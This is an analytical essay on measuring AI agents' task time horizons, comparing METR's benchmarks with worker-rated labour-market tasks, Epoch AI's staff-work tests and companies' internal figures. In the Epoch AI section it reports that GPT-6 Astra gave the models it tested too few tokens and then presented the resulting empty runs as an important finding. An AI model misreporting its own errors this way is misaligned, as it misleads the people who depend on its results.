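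Models performed worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. The task is probably the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), a collection of rated arguments that METR used to test Mythos 5.1 in September and METR (2026) used again for Opus 5.5 later that month. A program can quickly score a model on a dataset like this by comparing the model's ratings with the existing ones, even though no program could tell whether an argument is good.

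Evaluation design and argument scoring are therefore hard to verify in different ways. An expert has to read each new evaluation, whereas experts have to rate a set of arguments only once. In both tasks, the model gets no feedback while it works. An agent fixing a bug can run the tests and try again, but a model scoring an argument can't find out whether it was too generous. The ratings are also a weaker standard than a test because they depend on who gave them, and philosophers often disagree. If the raters agree only moderately, a model that scored arguments perfectly would still differ from the average rating.

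On an open-ended research task in June, METR had already seen Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Designing an evaluation requires the same judgement, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what results would change people's minds. METR's September tests of Mythos 5.1 included another open-ended research task, Sunlight, in which an agent writes a report on its research.

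By contrast, METR's other task from those tests, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, gives a clear numerical result. It is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. An agent can try a change, measure the training time and keep what works.

This difference matters for METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic published in the model's system card and METR (2026) released on 9 November. METR called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", an earlier Anthropic model, "on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a single optimisation task and therefore narrow evidence even for verifiable work. METR was uncertain but thought that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

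Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and thought that a fuller understanding would need much more work. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Results on the two judgement tasks support that expectation, because they show that models are improving but still behind people, and can't show whether the gap is closing as fast as horizons on verifiable tasks are growing.

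## Horizon tasks compared with the work people are paid to do

METR's suites consist of clearly specified technical work, apart from a few judgement tasks, and METR makes more modest claims about them than many readers assume. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no background could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster.

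METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. An agent at that level could do roughly what an outsider does in a day, and only in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve working with other people and meeting standards that no program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

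Background knowledge makes a large difference on short tasks. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. The difference probably shrinks as tasks get longer, because some of the time spent learning a project is the same whatever the task's length. If an outsider needs an extra hour to learn the project, a 10-minute task takes 70 minutes and an eight-hour task takes nine hours.

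### The 16 features of messy work

Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features of messiness, which capture part of the difference between horizon tasks and real work. At a given task length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but progress showed no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

The penalty for messiness shortens the horizon noticeably even within METR's suite. Suppose the messier half of the tasks has three more features on average than the cleaner half. An agent that succeeds on half of all tasks of a given length would then succeed on about 62% of the cleaner ones and 38% of the messier ones. With a typical steepness (b = 0.6), its horizon on the messier half would be about a third as long as on the cleaner half.

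Real projects may lie well outside this range. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would involve at least about six more features than their average task. Six more features would lower an agent's success rate by 48 percentage points, from 50% to 2%. The linear trend can't continue that far, since success can't fall below zero, so the ratings show the direction of the effect but not how short the horizon on such projects would be.

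### Witkin's critique

Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, that the graph gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin pointed out that no model in the paper scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and thought this should have been the main result because those tasks are more realistic.

Messiness alone can't explain a figure that low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 54% of all the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so if it succeeded on at most 30% of one half, it must have succeeded on nearly 80% of the other. At 8 points per messiness feature, a gap of about 50 points would require the halves to differ by six features on average. That is hardly possible when tasks average 3.2 features and none has more than 8. The messier tasks were probably also longer, and a horizon already accounts for length.

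Witkin's other main criticism was of the human times. METR recruited HCAST's 140 engineers mostly through its staff's professional networks, and the paper used about three successful attempts per task. METR paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed. Witkin argued that most people therefore earned more by working slowly, which would make the human times, and so the horizons, too long.

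The pay scheme may also have shortened METR's human times, because it encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and METR leaves out failed attempts. Nobody has measured how much hourly pay slowed people down, so the times could be too long or too short overall.

A common reply to Witkin is that if all the human times are off by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time does not change. Witkin answered that the error varies between tasks. Very short tasks take everyone about the same time, but specialists might finish the long ones much faster than METR's engineers did. The long tasks would then be shorter than METR estimates, and horizons would be growing more slowly.

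The argument is sound if expertise matters more on longer tasks, but the little evidence available suggests it matters more on shorter ones. METR timed contractors on six SWE-bench Verified problems. On the short problems, they took far longer than annotators had estimated for an engineer who knew the code, but on the longer ones they did not. If horizons were measured by the time such an engineer would need, early horizons would shrink more than recent ones, and growth would look faster. In the example of the extra hour, the time needed rises by 2.9 doublings between the two jobs for the outsider and by 5.6 for the insider.

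Six problems are too few to settle this, and knowing a project is different from knowing a field. Some of METR's tasks, such as the one on the MD5 algorithm, depend heavily on specialist knowledge, and a specialist might save more time on longer tasks of this kind.

Witkin also counted task families that might have leaked into training data. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in the paper's suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Concern about leaks is reasonable, but removing the public tasks from the revised suite changed most models' horizons only modestly, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the exception.

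METR gave Transformer no comment. A reader replied that critics should make concrete predictions about where the trend won't carry over, and noted that METR had since found exponential growth in several other subjects. Witkin's criticisms weaken any claim that a given model can do "five-hour work", but they weaken the case for the trend less. They also don't show how AI performs on ordinary paid work, which has to be tested with a different set of tasks.

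### Worker ratings of 6,648 labour-market tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026, revised July), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech built such a set of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. This left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, and the published results cover 6,648 of them.

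GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and including all the necessary information. For each example, five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that the example was realistic, estimated how long the job would take a person, and rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 means the work is minimally acceptable to a manager without edits, 8 means it is of average quality, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

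The final data contain 60,845 ratings. About 60% were 7 or higher, and the chance of such a rating hardly depended on the length of the job. The fitted curve, with t in minutes, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27·log10(t)

Each tenfold increase in human time lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. In METR's formula, this corresponds to a steepness b of about 0.08 per doubling, compared with roughly 0.6 for a typical agent on METR's tasks. The table compares this curve with that of a hypothetical agent that has the steepness typical on METR's tasks and the same 60% success rate at 2.75 hours, the median length of the jobs.

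| Human time | Worker ratings (b = 0.08) | METR's steepness (b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 79% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 38% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 13% |

With a curve this flat, a time horizon means very little. When work only has to meet the bare minimum standard, the curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, even though it pools all 41 models, including small ones from 2023. The horizon drops to 2.6 hours if the work must be of average quality. If it must be better than average, there is no horizon, because the predicted success rate is below 50% even for a one-minute job.

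In some occupations, a time horizon doesn't exist even in principle. Nguyen and Fithian require success to fall as tasks take humans longer, but Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the two in about half of the occupational groups. In legal work, for example, the average success rate was 49.8%, and success was estimated to rise slightly as tasks took humans longer.

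The flat curve also affects the doubling time, because a small improvement in success produces a large increase in the horizon. On the curve from Mertens and colleagues, a doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.08. The log-odds rose by about 0.36 a year, which was enough to give the best models a doubling time of 2.7 months and seemingly confirm METR's faster estimates. On METR's revised suite, a slope of b = 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days imply a rise of about 1.7 a year. If the workers' curve had METR's steepness, the 0.36 rise would give a doubling time of about 20 months.

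Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates for this reason. The best models reached 60% on 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The team calls steady improvement at all task lengths a "rising tide". They contrast it with the "crashing waves" implied by METR's steeper curves, where tasks of a given length go fairly quickly from mostly impossible to mostly solved. At METR's steepness and pace, a task goes from 10% to 90% success in about 2.6 years. At the pace of the worker ratings, the same change would take about 12 years.

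### Why the two curves differ so much

Mertens and colleagues applied their method to METR's data and got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, four times as steep as the slope in their own data. This probably understates the difference, because a single curve fitted to models of very different strength is flatter than the curve of any one of them. METR's usual b of 0.6 corresponds to a slope of about −2 per tenfold increase. When Mertens and colleagues fitted each model in their own data separately, the curves were mostly no steeper than the pooled one.

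They could rule out some explanations. Dropping METR's shortest tasks changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. They think the more important reason is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while their own are open-ended and draw on many kinds of knowledge.

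Subject alone doesn't explain it. In the "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, the closest to METR's tasks, the slope was −0.29, almost the same as for the whole sample. Format seems to matter more. An HCAST task that takes a person eight hours requires eight hours' worth of working code or its equivalent, and a program checks the result. A job that takes a worker 25 hours can hardly fit into a 150-word description and a 700-word answer. The worker may have estimated the time for the full job but rated a short written version of it, which would make the study's long tasks easier than their human times suggest.

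Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt performance on long tasks and so made the curve steeper, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words anyway. This is reasonable if raters compared each answer with everything the job should produce, but less convincing if they judged only whether the text was good for its length. The study also left out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, where an agent has the most chances to go wrong over a long job.

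The study is therefore better evidence of how widely models can produce acceptable text than of how long a project they can complete. It does show that how long tasks take people is a much weaker predictor of difficulty when the tasks are short written answers judged by people.

### Epoch AI's staff work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

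None of the work was good enough to use without changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement or picking up unwritten conventions.

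*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of those two models and four others on Epoch AI's work. None of the six met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Requiring agents to meet every criterion makes this standard very strict. If a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. To succeed half of the time, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows how an agent could improve a lot without finishing any more tasks, and then start finishing many of them within a short time. The same applies when maintainers review code, since a single flaw can make a patch unacceptable even if it passes all the tests.

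The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test leaves out the tasks that agents can already do, no model will meet the standard until a better one comes along. The finding that no model met the standard is therefore compatible with AI already doing some of the staff's work. The finding also comes from one organisation, where the staff whose jobs were being tested set the criteria.

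### Horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe their own employees' use of agents on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gave more detail on where agents speed up research and where they fall short.

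*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If the two kinds of task took people equally long, the gap between these two success rates would correspond to a sixteenfold difference in horizon at b = 0.6. An internal horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks researchers give agents, just as METR's depends on the mix in its suite.

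Naam compared the companies' internal horizons with METR's measure and concluded that extrapolations of METR's trend are badly wrong. At 80% success, an extrapolated METR horizon for the same model was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times the figure in the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model on 1 September, Naam's figure of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

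Both sides of the comparison use 80% success. But the METR horizons are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured, and they go well beyond what METR's older suite could measure. The table also converts METR's own November figure of 27 hours from 50% to 80% success, using two values for the steepness of the curve, and divides the results by the 12-minute and 9-minute horizons.

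| METR side, at 80% success | Horizon | Times OpenAI's | Times Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's figure for the best model | 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |
| Naam's figures for the companies' own models | 6.6 and 6.2 hours | 33 | 41 |
| November result, b = 0.6 | 5.4 hours | 27 | 36 |
| November result, b = 0.4 | 2.4 hours | 12 | 16 |

The extrapolation explains why the ratios of 133 and 177 are so large, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. METR's measured result still gives a horizon 12 to 36 times as long as the companies'. The ratio of 33 is near the top of that range, and the ratio of 41 is just above it. The estimates at 80% success are also uncertain, because Moss's and Barry's analyses disagree on whether METR's published horizons are too long or too short.

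The rest of the gap has several plausible causes, and the largest may be how human time is defined. METR's times come from outsiders, while OpenAI's may describe a researcher who knows the company's code. On only a few small jobs from its own code, METR found that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. At that ratio, 12 minutes of a researcher's time would be one to 3.6 hours of a contractor's, which is close to the 2.4 to 5.4 hours implied by METR's November result. The ratio may be different for OpenAI's researchers.

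The measured horizon also depends on whether success with human help counts. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the six months before September, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks with help, they would succeed on fewer than 30% alone, and at b = 0.6 their horizon without help would be less than a quarter as long. But an intervention does not always mean the agent failed, since a researcher may step in after a change of mind or to supply information that a METR task would have included from the start.

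Naam's critics pointed out that some requests at work are impossible or not worth finishing. This matters especially at 80% success. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and at b = 0.6 its 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.2. If 15% are impossible, it shrinks by a factor of five, and if 20% are, it disappears. METR's original suite probably had a smaller share of impossible tasks, because people completed most of it under timed conditions.

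The gap is smaller at 50% success. A curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range on a logarithmic scale, has a steepness of about 0.4 and crosses 50% at a little over two hours. METR's 27 hours is about 13 times that. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that OpenAI's two figures cover the same kinds of task and count success in the same way. Part of the difference between 13 and 33 comes from how the two curves flatten out, which is weak evidence about the agents' ability to do long tasks.

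Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a METR horizon as the length of task an employee can safely hand over. The gap is too large to attribute with confidence to any single difference in definition. But the ratios of 33 and 41 don't measure how much METR overstates agents' ability on messy work, because they combine any real difference in that ability with differences in human times, success criteria and impossible tasks.

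Naam's claim about growth would matter more for forecasts if it holds up. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR extrapolation, whose 3.6-month doubling time implies slightly more than a doubling over those four months. Slower growth on real work would fit the METR researcher's 2025 prediction that horizons on realistic tasks would lag behind those on well-defined ones.

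The tasks a company gives its agents change as the agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work and that agents were succeeding at it more often. If researchers assign harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon can stay flat while the agents get better. OpenAI could separate the change in tasks from the improvement in agents by keeping a fixed sample of past requests, with the original files and instructions, and running each new model on it.
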